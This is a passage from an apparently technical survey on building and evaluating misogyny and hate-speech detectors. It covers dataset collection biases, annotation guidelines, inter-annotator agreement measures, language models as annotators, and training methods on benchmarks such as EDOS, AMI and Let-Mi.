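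More than 70% of the sexist tweets in that dataset also came from two accounts, so a system could score well by learning how those two people write. AMI and ArMI may have a similar problem, since both took posts from the timelines of declared misogynists. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author.

They also found that in three datasets built around chosen topics or search terms, between 33% and 51% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms, compared with between 65% and 77% in three datasets that started from random posts. Searching by topic seems to find more implicit abuse, which researchers need more examples of, but it also lets a classifier guess the right label from a post's topic.

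Collection may also affect which mistakes systems make. The organisers of HatEval and EDOS each looked at the test posts that all of their best systems got wrong:

| | HatEval (English) | EDOS |
|---|---|---|
| Systems compared | Best 3 | Best 10 |
| Errors shared by all of them | 569 | 162 |
| False alarms | 507 (89.1%) | 62 (38.3%) |
| Missed posts | 62 (10.9%) | 100 (61.7%) |
| Hateful or sexist share of training data | 42% | 24% |

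Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to their more varied data. Much of the sexism in EDOS is subtle and shares few words with open abuse, so systems miss it. Animosity, the category for implicit sexism, makes up 41% of the missed posts, compared with 34% of all sexist posts in the test set, which fits this explanation.

Another possible cause is the balance of the training data. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey, reports Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's finding that the ratio of offensive to normal examples involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. A system trained on 42% hateful posts will tend to flag more than one trained on 24%.

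Another possible explanation is that HatEval's training and test tweets came from different collections. Basile and colleagues took most of their training tweets about women from the earlier AMI competitions, but gathered the test tweets between July and September 2018. *CiTIUS-COLE at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (2019) describes a system whose F1 fell from about 81% on the training data to 36% on the official test. Some of that drop could be overfitting, where a system memorises its training examples. The change of collection can't be the whole explanation, because the Spanish training data had the same mixed origin, yet false alarms made up a smaller share of the shared errors there, at 76%.

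The systems differed as well. HatEval's best English entry, a fairly simple classifier from 2019, had a macro-F1 of 0.65, while the leading EDOS teams mostly combined several large fine-tuned encoders. HatEval's figures also include tweets about immigrants. The organisers' explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the same system on both datasets, with the same proportion of hateful posts in each.

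The mix of posts may matter more than their number. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues measured how closely the targets of hate in research datasets matched those in *HateDay*'s random tweets, for eight languages and four countries. Detectors did better where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76), while performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data. With only twelve cases, this is suggestive at best. The comparison also covers which groups people attack, not which kind of misogyny they express, but the AMI data suggests that the same problem affects behaviour categories.

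### When the categories change between training and test

The English tweets that Fersini, Nozza and Rosso released for AMI in 2018 had a very different mix of categories in the training and test sets:

| Category | Misogynous training tweets | Misogynous test tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Discredit | 1,014 (57%) | 141 (31%) |
| Sexual harassment and threats | 352 (20%) | 44 (10%) |
| Stereotype and objectification | 179 (10%) | 140 (30%) |
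| Dominance | 148 (8%) | 124 (27%) |
| Derailing | 92 (5%) | 11 (2%) |

The share of misogynous tweets was almost the same in the training set (45%) and the test set (46%), but the mix of categories changed. A system that defaulted to discredit in uncertain cases would be right more than half the time on the training set but less than a third of the time on the test set. Many of the tweets it got wrong would be dominance or stereotyping, which had few training examples. Macro-F1 does not correct for choosing discredit too often.

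This shift probably helps explain the low categorisation scores in English, where the best average F1 for category and target together was 0.41. The Italian categories shifted only about half as much, and the best official score there was 0.49. That is still low, so the shift cannot explain most of the gap between the two tasks. English detectors also did worse than Italian ones, with a best accuracy of 0.70 against 0.84, even though the balance of misogynous and non-misogynous tweets was stable. Either the English test tweets differed from the training tweets in other ways too, or the English set was harder. Fersini, Nozza and Rosso give no reason for the shift. It could have come from how they divided the tweets, from collecting them at different times, or from annotators applying the categories differently.

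### Access, deletion and slang

Collecting posts has become harder since most of these datasets were made. Mulki and Ghanem used Twitter's official interface for downloading tweets in bulk. Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026), who built *MISO-BR*, a dataset of 896 posts in Brazilian Portuguese, report that the platform, now called X, began charging for basic access in March 2023. They could not afford the fee, so they copied posts from the site with an automated program, which X temporarily blocked. The large random samples by Tonneau and his co-authors all date from September 2022, just before the platform changed owners, so there is no equally good estimate of how common hate speech is on X in 2026.

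Passos and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort their 614 collected posts before people labelled any. It rated 259 as neutral, and they discarded those without checking a sample. As they acknowledge, such a model may overlook ironic or coded misogyny, and nobody knows how much of it was in the discarded posts. This kind of sorting saves annotators a lot of time, but a detector trained on the remaining posts may miss the same kinds of misogyny the model missed.

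Posts also disappear. When Tonneau and colleagues checked their 706 hateful tweets five months later, 20.4% had gone because someone had deleted the tweet or Twitter had suspended the account. Datasets shared only as tweet IDs therefore shrink, because others have to download the tweets again. Harmless tweets disappeared almost as often, which suggests that deletion reduces the size of a dataset more than it changes the balance between hateful and harmless tweets.

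The language in a dataset also goes out of date. The EDOS posts date from 2016 to 2018, so a system trained on them in 2026 learns slang that is at least eight years old. Let-Mi covers only two weeks, and Mulki and Ghanem had to teach their annotators expressions that look harmless to outsiders. One was the word for an oak tree, which means a liar in a Lebanese idiom. Others had taken on a violent meaning during the protests.

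## Labelling posts and measuring agreement

After researchers collect posts, people have to read them and decide which are misogynistic and in what way. For EDOS, Kirk and colleagues hired 19 women, who labelled 20,000 posts over two months in 2022.

### From guidelines to final labels

Kirk and colleagues gave their annotators written guidelines with definitions, explanatory notes, examples and edge cases. "This woman is just stupid" is an edge case. It insults a woman but doesn't attack her for being a woman, so it falls outside the EDOS definition of sexism. Annotators still labelled some posts like it as sexist.

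Annotation guidelines rarely work at the first attempt. Zeinert and colleagues developed their Danish codebook through repeated rounds of annotation. Kirk and colleagues trained their annotators in several pilot rounds, then used the annotators' feedback to revise the guidelines during the main project. Revising guidelines during a project helps with later posts, but the earliest labels may follow slightly different rules from the last ones.

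Each annotator first had to pass a screening test of 200 posts covering all eleven subtypes. Three annotators then labelled each post. If they did not all agree on whether a post was sexist, an expert decided. An expert decided the category only when all three annotators chose different ones. The experts were two women from the research team and two of the most experienced annotators.

If two annotators labelled the map post as derogation and the third chose animosity, the majority label would stand and no expert would review it. The category labels therefore got less checking than the yes-or-no labels, although the categories are harder to get right.

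Annotators read threats and abuse for hours at a time. Of the 12 annotators who answered a background survey, seven had been targets of online sexism. Kirk and colleagues paid £16 an hour (£20 for experts), kept a group chat open for problems and asked the annotators about their well-being at the end. The annotators generally felt well supported, and a few asked for a workshop on the findings.

### One policy or personal judgement

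*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches to labelling. In prescriptive annotation, which Kirk and colleagues chose, all annotators apply the same written policy and set their own views aside. In descriptive annotation, researchers ask annotators for their own views.

A written policy suits a platform that has to enforce its own rules consistently. A copy of Facebook's guidelines for moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Under a policy, disagreement between annotators points to a mistake or a gap in the guidelines, which researchers can fix. Outsiders can also read the policy and object to it. However, someone has to choose which view of sexism to write down, and that choice may ignore the views of minorities.

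Annotators' personal judgements show which posts people disagree on and which groups see them differently. EXIST, for example, has labels from women and men in three age bands, and *Demographic Biases and Gaps in the Perception of Sexism* (2025) uses them to examine whose perception of sexism language models reproduce. Researchers can also train systems on the split votes. However, capturing a representative range of opinion may require dozens or even hundreds of annotators per post, and it is hard to tell real disagreement from carelessness.

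Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement between annotators |
|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 74% |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% |

The short definition made almost no difference. People who received it also tended to disagree about the same tweets as people giving their personal view, which suggests that they fell back on their own opinions. Many category schemes define each behaviour in only a sentence or two, so the labels may contain more personal opinion than the schemes' designers intended. The experiment covered only a yes-or-no question, though, and detailed guidelines might help less when annotators must choose between overlapping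 categories.

### Trained annotators or crowd workers

Crowd workers do small paid tasks online, usually with little training. Researchers can recruit many of them quickly, which suits projects that need many opinions. Trained annotators can learn long guidelines and ask about difficult posts, and researchers can look after them more easily.

Before choosing annotators, Kirk and colleagues gave 200 posts with known answers to 176 crowd workers and collected seven labels for each post. The crowd's majority vote labelled nearly every post sexist, so it was right for 96% of the sexist posts but only 4% of the others. It chose the right category for 28% of the 57 sexist posts, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four categories. The majority vote of the 19 trained women was right 96% of the time on whether a post was sexist and 84% of the time on the category.

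The gap is too large to dismiss, but the comparison probably makes the trained women look better than they are, because these appear to be the same 200 posts they had to do well on to be hired. Some crowd workers may also have misunderstood the task, since the crowd's result is so poor.

The trained women's results also got worse as the labels became more specific, falling to 72% for the eleven subtypes. Because a majority vote should cancel out most individual slips, the remaining errors seem to come more from shared misreadings of the guidelines, or from posts whose correct label is debatable.

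Other projects define expertise differently. *BiaSWE* (2025), a Swedish misogyny dataset, used researchers from the humanities and social sciences along with people from civil society groups. Passos and colleagues trained three non-specialists for their Brazilian dataset and acknowledge as a limitation that only one of them was a woman.

### Kappa and alpha

Annotators will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually report a figure that corrects for this. The most common is kappa:

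kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators each label half of the posts misogynistic. If they labelled at random, they would both say yes to a quarter of the posts and both say no to another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.50. If they agree on 90% of posts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

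The same 90% agreement is less impressive when one label is much more common than the other. If each annotator labels only one post in ten misogynistic, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. This is why the groups in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues differ more on kappa than on raw agreement. Kappa was 0.78 for the group with detailed guidelines, 0.20 for the group giving personal views and 0.15 for the group with the short definition.

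For categories, chance agreement is the sum of the squared shares. For the misogynous tweets in AMI's English training data, where discredit alone makes up 57%, that gives:

0.57² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.08² + 0.05² ≈ 0.38

Two annotators who agreed on 70% of these tweets would have a kappa of (0.70 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 0.52.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, while Fleiss' kappa handles three or more by counting the pairs who agree. Passos and colleagues had three annotators label 816 posts as misogynistic or not. All three agreed on 687 posts and split two to one on 129. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three pairs agrees, so observed agreement was (687 + 129 ÷ 3) ÷ 816 = 0.895. Chance agreement was 0.503, which gives a kappa of 0.788. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, is similar but can also handle posts with missing labels.

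Passos and colleagues warn against comparing their kappa with those of other datasets. They deliberately built a sample with a large share of misogynistic posts, which made chance agreement much lower than it would be in a random sample.

### How agreement differs between the two tasks

Six experts labelled the 2018 AMI data, and Fersini, Nozza and Rosso reported agreement separately for each decision. In both languages, agreement was much lower on a post's category than on whether the post was misogynous. The table compares these figures with those from three other collections.

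| Collection | Decision | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AMI, English | Misogynous or not | 0.81 |
| AMI, English | Category | 0.45 |
| AMI, English | Individual or general target | 0.49 |
| AMI, Italian | Misogynous or not | 0.96 |
| AMI, Italian | Category | 0.68 |
| AMI, Italian | Individual or general target | 0.76 |
| Passos and colleagues | Misogynistic or not | 0.79 (kappa) |
| Let-Mi | "None" or one of seven categories | 0.83 (alpha) |
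| ArMI, added tweets | "None" or one of seven categories | 0.67 (alpha) |

The AMI overview does not name its measure of agreement. If it is kappa, and if the category figure covers only misogynous tweets, the English annotators agreed on whether a tweet was misogynous about 91% of the time and on its category about 66% of the time. Kappa's correction for chance does not explain the lower category figure, because chance agreement is lower for the categories (38%) than for the yes-or-no question (about 50%).

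The number of options cannot fully explain the low agreement either. The target question has only two answers, yet agreement on it in English was almost as low as on the category. Tweets can mention users who are not the target of the abuse, which Fersini, Nozza and Rosso give as a reason for systems' mistakes. This could confuse annotators as well.

Let-Mi is an apparent exception. Its alpha of 82.9% across eight labels mostly reflects agreement on "none" and discredit, which make up 87% of its tweets. At least one annotator dissented on 1,074 of the 6,603 tweets, more than the 835 in the six smaller categories combined, so the annotators could have disagreed on every one of those 835 and still reached about the same alpha. Separate figures for each category would show how well annotators agreed on the smaller ones, but Mulki and Ghanem give only the overall figure. They also discarded the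 53 tweets on which all three annotators chose different labels, which removed some of the hardest cases.

Two of the Let-Mi annotators were women and one was a man. Kappa was 86.2% between the two women, and 81.6% and 80.8% between the man and each of the women. One tweet told a journalist to come to the protests because she seemed to want "a perfect slap". Both women labelled it a threat of violence, while the man labelled it derailing. He also labelled the tweet about Botox as damning, while the women labelled it as stereotyping.

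Mulki and Ghanem conclude that the women were more sensitive to threats. That is plausible, but because only one annotator was a man, we can't tell whether the difference comes from his gender or his individual habits. In another of their examples, "Wishing you a next beating", he and one of the women labelled the post a threat of violence, while the other woman labelled it derailing.

Mulki and Ghanem used the same guidelines but only two annotators for the tweets they added to make ArMI, and alpha was 66.5%. They call this level of agreement "tentative", yet they describe the merged dataset as reliable. The added tweets covered more dialects, and many came from searches for stereotypes, so the annotators may have faced more difficult choices between categories. Two annotators also cannot produce a majority label when they disagree.

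### What low agreement means for a system's score

When three annotators split two to one, a different three might have chosen the other label, and a system cannot learn to predict that variation from the text. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which covers sexism in Arabic comments, found that models made errors on 30–45% of contested posts. By comparison, one of the three annotators, picked at random, would differ from the majority on a third of those posts.

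The AMI results fit this explanation. Annotators agreed more on the Italian posts than on the English ones in both tasks, and systems also scored higher on Italian in both. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two languages and the mix of categories in the English test set differed so much from the mix in the training set.

However, a system can match the majority label more often than annotators agree with one another, because a majority label is usually more reliable than any one person's. If each annotator independently gives the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time, two of them will agree on 82% of posts. The majority of three will be right on about 97%, so a perfect system would match their label that often. This advantage holds only if the annotators' mistakes are independent. If they disagree about what counts as dominance, adding votes only shows which view is more common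 among the people hired.

In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), two researchers labelled 300 parliamentary speeches by the speaker's position on women's political rights, agreeing with a kappa of 0.64. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.71 with those final labels, higher than the researchers' initial agreement with each other.

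Detectors can also lose points because the labels are wrong. Two members of the EDOS team reread 100 test posts that the ten best detectors had all misclassified, and decided that the original label was wrong for 24 of them, though nine of those were debatable. These posts were among the hardest in the dataset, so the overall rate of wrong labels is probably much lower.

### Language models as annotators

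Researchers increasingly use language models to label posts, mainly to save money. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used model labels to train classifiers for hate speech on TikTok. Classifiers trained on 3,800 labels from a GPT model did as well as or slightly better than those trained on 3,800 human labels. With about 25,000 model labels, which in total cost a tenth as much as the human labels, they outperformed the classifiers trained on human labels on three of the four encoders.

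Models' labels often agree well with people's on yes-or-no questions. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini matched human labels for hate speech 86% of the time on an existing dataset and 88% on new texts. Most of its mismatches were harmless texts that it labelled hateful. Claude made the opposite mistake on the parliamentary speeches, missing roughly half of those the researchers had flagged, though it was usually right when it labelled a speech sexist. A model's errors on one kind of text therefore don't reliably predict its errors on another.

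There is less evidence on agreement about categories of misogyny. For *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, which has three labels, an expert labelled 100 comments, and the expert's agreement (kappa) was 0.60 with GPT-5.5 and 0.53 with Grok 4.3.

Some of the more pessimistic results come from older models. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on Bangla hate speech. Small differences in the instructions changed the labels, and larger models were not consistently better.

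Models also tend to have trouble with the same posts as people. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that the best predictor of whether a model would agree with an annotator was how divided the human annotators were, and that the annotator's demographic group mattered less. Using a model may therefore save more work on easy posts than on the difficult ones, where researchers most need help.

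*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators. A model passes if, after allowing for its lower cost, it does about as well as or better than at least half of them. The test requires the same people to label every post, so it can't be used on projects like EDOS, where three of the 19 annotators labelled each post.

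*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The test takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures agreement again. It repeats this on many random samples. By default, the model passes if the results show with enough confidence that disagreement has risen by less than 10%. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. With the best prompting method for each model, 95 of the 201 model-dataset combinations passed. Whether a combination passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, but no model passed on the only hate speech dataset. None of the datasets covered categories of misogyny.

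Whether a model passes also depends on whose labels the researchers use. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the annotators as a whole, but only one passed against each of 13 demographic groups separately. A model could likewise pass against a mixed group of annotators but label threats differently from the women in that group.

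## Training the detector and the categoriser

Once they have labelled posts, researchers can train a detector and a categoriser separately, treat both tasks as one, or train a single network with an output for each. All three approaches use a loss, a number that measures how far a system's predictions are from the labels. Training adjusts the system in small steps to reduce it. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

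loss for one post = −log(probability the system gave the correct label)

With natural logarithms, a system that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. If it gives the correct label a probability of only 0.1, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

### Three ways to join the tasks

In a cascade, the detector classifies every post and the categoriser classifies only the posts the detector flagged. Researchers train each with its own cross-entropy loss, averaging the detector's over all the training posts and the categoriser's over the misogynistic ones. They can therefore use a different model for each task and retrain one without changing the other. They also train the categoriser only to tell categories apart.

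The drawback is that mistakes accumulate. Suppose the detector has a recall of 0.85 and the categoriser picks the right category 65% of the time. If their errors are independent, the share of misogynistic posts that the cascade both finds and sorts correctly is:

0.85 × 0.65 ≈ 0.55

If the detector's and categoriser's errors are unrelated, out of 100 misogynistic posts, 15 never reach the categoriser, about 30 get the wrong category and about 55 get the right one. The errors are probably related, because a subtle stereotype is hard both to detect and to categorise. The detector would then mostly miss posts that the categoriser would have got wrong anyway, and more than 55% of the posts would get the right category. With these two rates, the share could be from 50% to 65%.

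The EDOS category scores don't account for the detector's false alarms, because the categorisers received only sexist posts. In a working cascade, the detector also passes on posts it has wrongly flagged, and a categoriser with no "none" option has to put each of them in a category.

*Mario at EXIST 2025* (Tian, Trippas and Rizoiu, 2025) describes a cascade that came first in all three text tasks of that year's competition when the organisers scored systems against a single correct answer. The team left the underlying language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each task. The category adapter relied on the annotators' yes-or-no labels in training but on the detector's predictions in use, so its training didn't cover the detector's mistakes. The team also added a penalty to the loss for giving any category a high probability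 after the detector had classified a post as not sexist. Their experiments varied the training languages and the size of the adapters but not the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty helped.

A flat classifier does both tasks at once by treating "none" as one more category. Mulki and Ghanem used this design for Let-Mi, with seven categories plus "none" and a single cross-entropy loss over all eight. It is simple, and there is no separate detector that could wrongly discard a post before it is categorised. But "none" makes up 52% of the tweets, so it has a large influence on training. The loss also doesn't weight mistakes by how serious they are. It penalises labelling a threat "none" no more than labelling it "damning", although a moderator would still see the threat in the second case.

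A flat classifier can also miss a post that is probably misogynistic by its own estimates. Suppose it gives the map post a probability of 0.40 for "none", 0.35 for stereotyping and 0.25 for dominance. The most likely single label is "none", even though the two misogynistic categories add up to 0.60. Developers can avoid this by first adding up the probabilities of the misogynistic categories to decide whether to flag the post, then choosing a category.

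The remaining design is a shared encoder with a separate output layer for each task, which researchers call multi-task or joint training:

total loss = detection loss + λ × category loss

The weight λ controls how much the category loss counts. Researchers leave this loss out for non-misogynistic posts. If a post can have several labels, the category loss consists of one yes-or-no loss per category. Joint training lets the categoriser benefit from what the encoder learns from non-misogynistic posts, but the two tasks may also require conflicting changes to the encoder.

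Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) used a version of this design for sexist memes in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, with a small shared network on top of a fixed encoder. They calculated the final probability of each category by multiplying the probability that the meme is sexist by the probability that it belongs to the category if it is sexist. If those are 0.6 and 0.5, the final probability is 0.3.

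The system learns how much weight to give each task, instead of using a λ chosen by hand. Each task's loss L becomes L ÷ (2σ²) + log σ, where σ is a number the system adjusts during training. For a given L, this expression is smallest when σ² = L, so a task with twice the loss gets half the weight. This stops a difficult task from dominating training, but it may give too little weight to categorisation, which is usually the harder task.

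The team trained the same design twice with different random starting values. On a held-out tenth of the training memes, macro-F1 for the categories was 0.40 in one run and 0.45 in the other. A difference of a few points between two categorisers can therefore be due to chance.

Joint training has had mixed results. On Let-Mi, Mulki and Ghanem trained one BERT model on detection, categories and targets together. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.90 for detection and from 0.82 to 0.88 for targets, but fell from 0.35 to 0.34 for categories. On EDOS, *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) reports that joint training made no difference to detection, clearly helped with the four categories and did worse than separate training on the eleven subtypes. Zhou (2023), in *PingAnLifeInsurance at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, found that joint training helped with detection and the four categories. It didn't improve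 the most detailed labels in any of these experiments, perhaps because a class with a few dozen posts has little influence on an encoder also trained on thousands of other posts.

### From word counts to fine-tuned encoders

Mulki and Ghanem compared several generations of systems on Let-Mi. The simplest counts word n-grams, which are single words or short runs of words, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the rest of the collection. Simona Frenda and colleagues designed another in 2018 for English and Spanish. It counts character n-grams, or short runs of letters, which help with unusual spellings because "stupid" and "stuuupid" both contain "stu" and "pid". It also uses lexicons, including one of words linked to stereotypes, such as those about cooking and childcare. Mulki and Ghanem translated the lexicons into Arabic with Google Translate and had three classifiers vote on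 each tweet.

Counts of single words can't distinguish "women should obey men" from "men should obey women". Longer n-grams capture some word order, but an encoder can represent the whole sentence. The comparison also included an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads words in sequence.

| System on Let-Mi (2021) | Detection, macro-F1 | Categories, macro-F1 | Categories, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
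| Word n-grams | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Character n-grams and lexicons | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| LSTM | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| BERT (the Arabic version) | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

BERT was the best detector but a worse categoriser than either n-gram system. Mulki and Ghanem suggest that it had too few training examples. They cite earlier research in which pretrained models lost their advantage with fewer than about 5,000 examples. Let-Mi provided about 4,000, and most categories had no more than about 200.

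BERT was as accurate as the system with character n-grams and lexicons, so the difference in macro-F1 must come largely from the small categories. If the test set has three harassment tweets and a system finds one of them with no false alarms, its F1 for harassment is 0.50. That adds 0.06 to its macro-F1, and the whole gap between the two systems is 0.08. BERT clearly had trouble with rare categories, but a result that depends on so few tweets doesn't show that n-grams are better at categorisation in general.

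Kirk and colleagues trained a word-counting baseline on EDOS that scored 0.23 on the four categories, slightly below random guessing at 0.24, while a small fine-tuned encoder scored 0.55. Let-Mi's tweets come from a much narrower source, so the same words probably recur much more often than in EDOS. The learning methods also differed, so the collections may not be the only reason for the different results.

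Even on Let-Mi, a tweet's wording sometimes did little to help classify it. Mulki and Ghanem found that their best categoriser missed sarcasm, as in a tweet asking a woman how she had become a journalist. It also missed curses that users had invented. One of these in effect prays for a journalist to lose her voice, using anatomical terms that a system is unlikely to have seen in another curse.

### Continued pretraining and ensembles

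Encoders first learn from general text, such as books and web pages, which may contain little of the slang on incel forums. Continued pretraining trains them further on unlabelled posts from the sites where they will be used. Researchers hide typically 15% of the words and train the encoder to fill them in. This step needs no annotators, so nobody has to read more abuse to label it. Researchers then fine-tune the encoder on the labelled posts as usual.

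Kirk and colleagues released two million unlabelled posts for this purpose and tested the method on two encoders, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTa (a more recent design).

| System on EDOS (2023), macro-F1 | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| DistilBERT | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| DistilBERT, continued pretraining | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
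| DeBERTa | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa, continued pretraining | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Best competition entry | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

Continued pretraining made no difference to DeBERTa's detection score but more than doubled its score on the subtypes. DistilBERT's scores changed little, with a slight drop on the four categories.

DeBERTa's improvement probably overstates what the method can do, because its starting scores were unusually low. In *SSS at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Rallabandi, Singhal and Seth (2023) fine-tuned DeBERTa on the labelled posts alone and got higher scores, 0.64 on the four categories and 0.43 on the subtypes. Their scores come from the development set, a smaller set for checking systems before the final test, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Different training settings or a larger version of DeBERTa are more likely explanations.

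Evidence from the rest of the competition is also mixed. Zhou, whose system won the binary task, reports that continued pretraining significantly improved both detection and classification into the eleven subtypes. But another team trained only on the labelled posts and came within 0.001 of Zhou's score. Kirk and colleagues found that, across all the entries, the type of training seemed to matter less than the type of model.

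The top three entries in each task were all ensembles, meaning they combined several models or several runs of one model. The simplest kind takes a majority vote, which helps for the same reason it does among annotators. Rallabandi and colleagues combined three versions of DeBERTa that each scored about 0.835 on detection, and the vote scored 0.841. On the subtypes, voting raised their best score from 0.434 to 0.447. These gains are modest, given that they require running several models on every post.

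### Weighting and resampling rare categories

Ordinary cross-entropy counts every post equally, so a system can lower its loss more by improving slightly on a common category than by learning a rare one. Class weights correct for this by multiplying the loss for each post by a number that depends on its label. Rallabandi and colleagues used the standard formula:

weight = total posts ÷ (number of classes × posts in this class)

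For Let-Mi's eight labels, this would give the 17 harassment tweets a weight of 6,550 ÷ (8 × 17), or about 48, and the 2,327 discredit tweets a weight of about 0.35. Each class would then have the same total influence, but one harassment tweet would count as much as about 137 discredit tweets. One wrong label or unusual phrase could therefore change much of what the system learns about harassment.

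Focal loss gives more weight to posts that the system finds difficult, whatever their category. If p is the probability of the correct label, the loss becomes:

−(1 − p)² × log p

With an exponent of 2, focal loss keeps only 1% of a post's usual loss when the system gives the post's label a probability of 0.9, but 49% when that probability is 0.3. In this field, the difficult posts include many with doubtful labels, like those Kirk and colleagues found when they reread EDOS test posts. Focal loss would give these posts a larger share of the training loss.

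Neither focal loss nor class weights helped Rallabandi and colleagues. On detection, DeBERTa scored 0.8348 with ordinary loss and 0.8346 with focal loss, and adding class weights lowered the score. Focal loss did worse than ordinary loss on the categories and subtypes.

Resampling changes the training set instead of the loss. Oversampling repeats rare posts, which has much the same effect as giving them a higher weight. Undersampling removes common ones. Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025), in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, tried removing some of the non-sexist posts and kept whichever settings worked best on their development data. They used undersampling in two of their three systems for classifying the writer's intention but in none of their category systems. Removing non-sexist posts makes the classes more even but gives the system no more examples of objectification to learn from.

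Alajmi and Pergola (2025), in *When in Doubt, Consult*, got better results by combining several methods. They started with Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier, and added class weights, focal loss, training batches with a more even mix of classes, and labelled posts from other datasets. For detection, they also tuned the threshold, the probability above which the system flags a post. Macro-F1 on EDOS rose from 0.78 to 0.90 for detection, from 0.59 to 0.63 for the four categories, and from 0.37 to 0.42 for the subtypes.

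They added these methods all at once, so their results don't show which ones mattered. But the largest gain by far was in detection, where the classes are much less uneven than among the subtypes. That suggests the extra data or the threshold helped more than the class balancing. This would also fit the disappointing results of Rallabandi and colleagues.

### Generating examples from definitions

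Researchers can also have a language model write new examples of rare categories. In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) gave GPT-4o a training post and the EDOS definition of its subtype, and asked it to write three variations in the informal style of Reddit or Gab. Each variation kept the original post's label, so the 56 threats of harm produced 168 more.

Earlier EDOS systems had also used definitions. Goldzycher (2023), in *CL-UZH at SemEval-2023 Task 10*, used label descriptions in a jointly trained model and scored 0.45 on the eleven subtypes, just above the competition median of 0.42. Khan and colleagues instead used the definitions to create training data. They compared their method with a plain instruction to write more examples, and tested both on the five rarest subtypes and on all eleven. The scores below come from ensembles.

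| Generated examples | Eleven subtypes, macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.521 |
| All eleven subtypes, no definitions | 0.536 |
| All eleven subtypes, with definitions | 0.561 |
| Five rarest subtypes, no definitions | 0.560 |
| Five rarest subtypes, with definitions | 0.602 |

Concentrating on the five rarest subtypes worked better than generating examples for every subtype, probably because the latter leaves the proportions between subtypes unchanged. Those five subtypes improved the most. Compared with the ensemble without generated examples, the best one correctly labelled 42 more of the 57 dehumanising attacks in the test set and eight more of the 14 condescending explanations.

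The definitions seem to help, but how much they help is less certain. With examples for the five rarest subtypes, the best single model scored 0.557 with definitions and 0.547 without. Most of the four-point advantage in the table appeared only after the models voted. The ensemble scored 0.602 with Mistral-7B breaking ties, and 0.588 to 0.590 with either of two other models breaking them. That comparison used the test set, so 0.602 is slightly optimistic if the comparison influenced the choice of Mistral-7B. All three versions beat the 2023 winner's 0.561.

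Khan and colleagues also had a language model describe the tone, stereotypes and likely intent of training posts that DeBERTa had misclassified, then attached each description to its post. This gave their best detection score, 0.882, but helped less with classifying subtypes.

Another weakness of generated examples is that they copy labels that annotators often disagreed on. Khan and colleagues found that all three EDOS annotators had chosen the same subtype for 29% of the posts finally labelled as casual slurs, the highest figure for any subtype, and for none of the 91 posts labelled as backhanded compliments. For 79% of those compliments, all three annotators had chosen different labels and an expert had to decide. Generating more compliments that match the definition gives a system clearer examples of the category, but it can't show whether the original posts belonged there.

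### Results since 2025

The Let-Mi scores from 2021 and the EDOS competition scores from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Later systems have improved on all three EDOS tasks:

| Macro-F1 on EDOS | Sexist or not | Four categories | Eleven subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competition entries, 2023 | 0.875 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| Khan and colleagues, best for each task | 0.882 | 0.728 | 0.602 |
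| Alajmi and Pergola, fine-tuned model alone | 0.899 | 0.628 | 0.419 |
| Alajmi and Pergola, uncertain posts sent to larger language models | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.590 |

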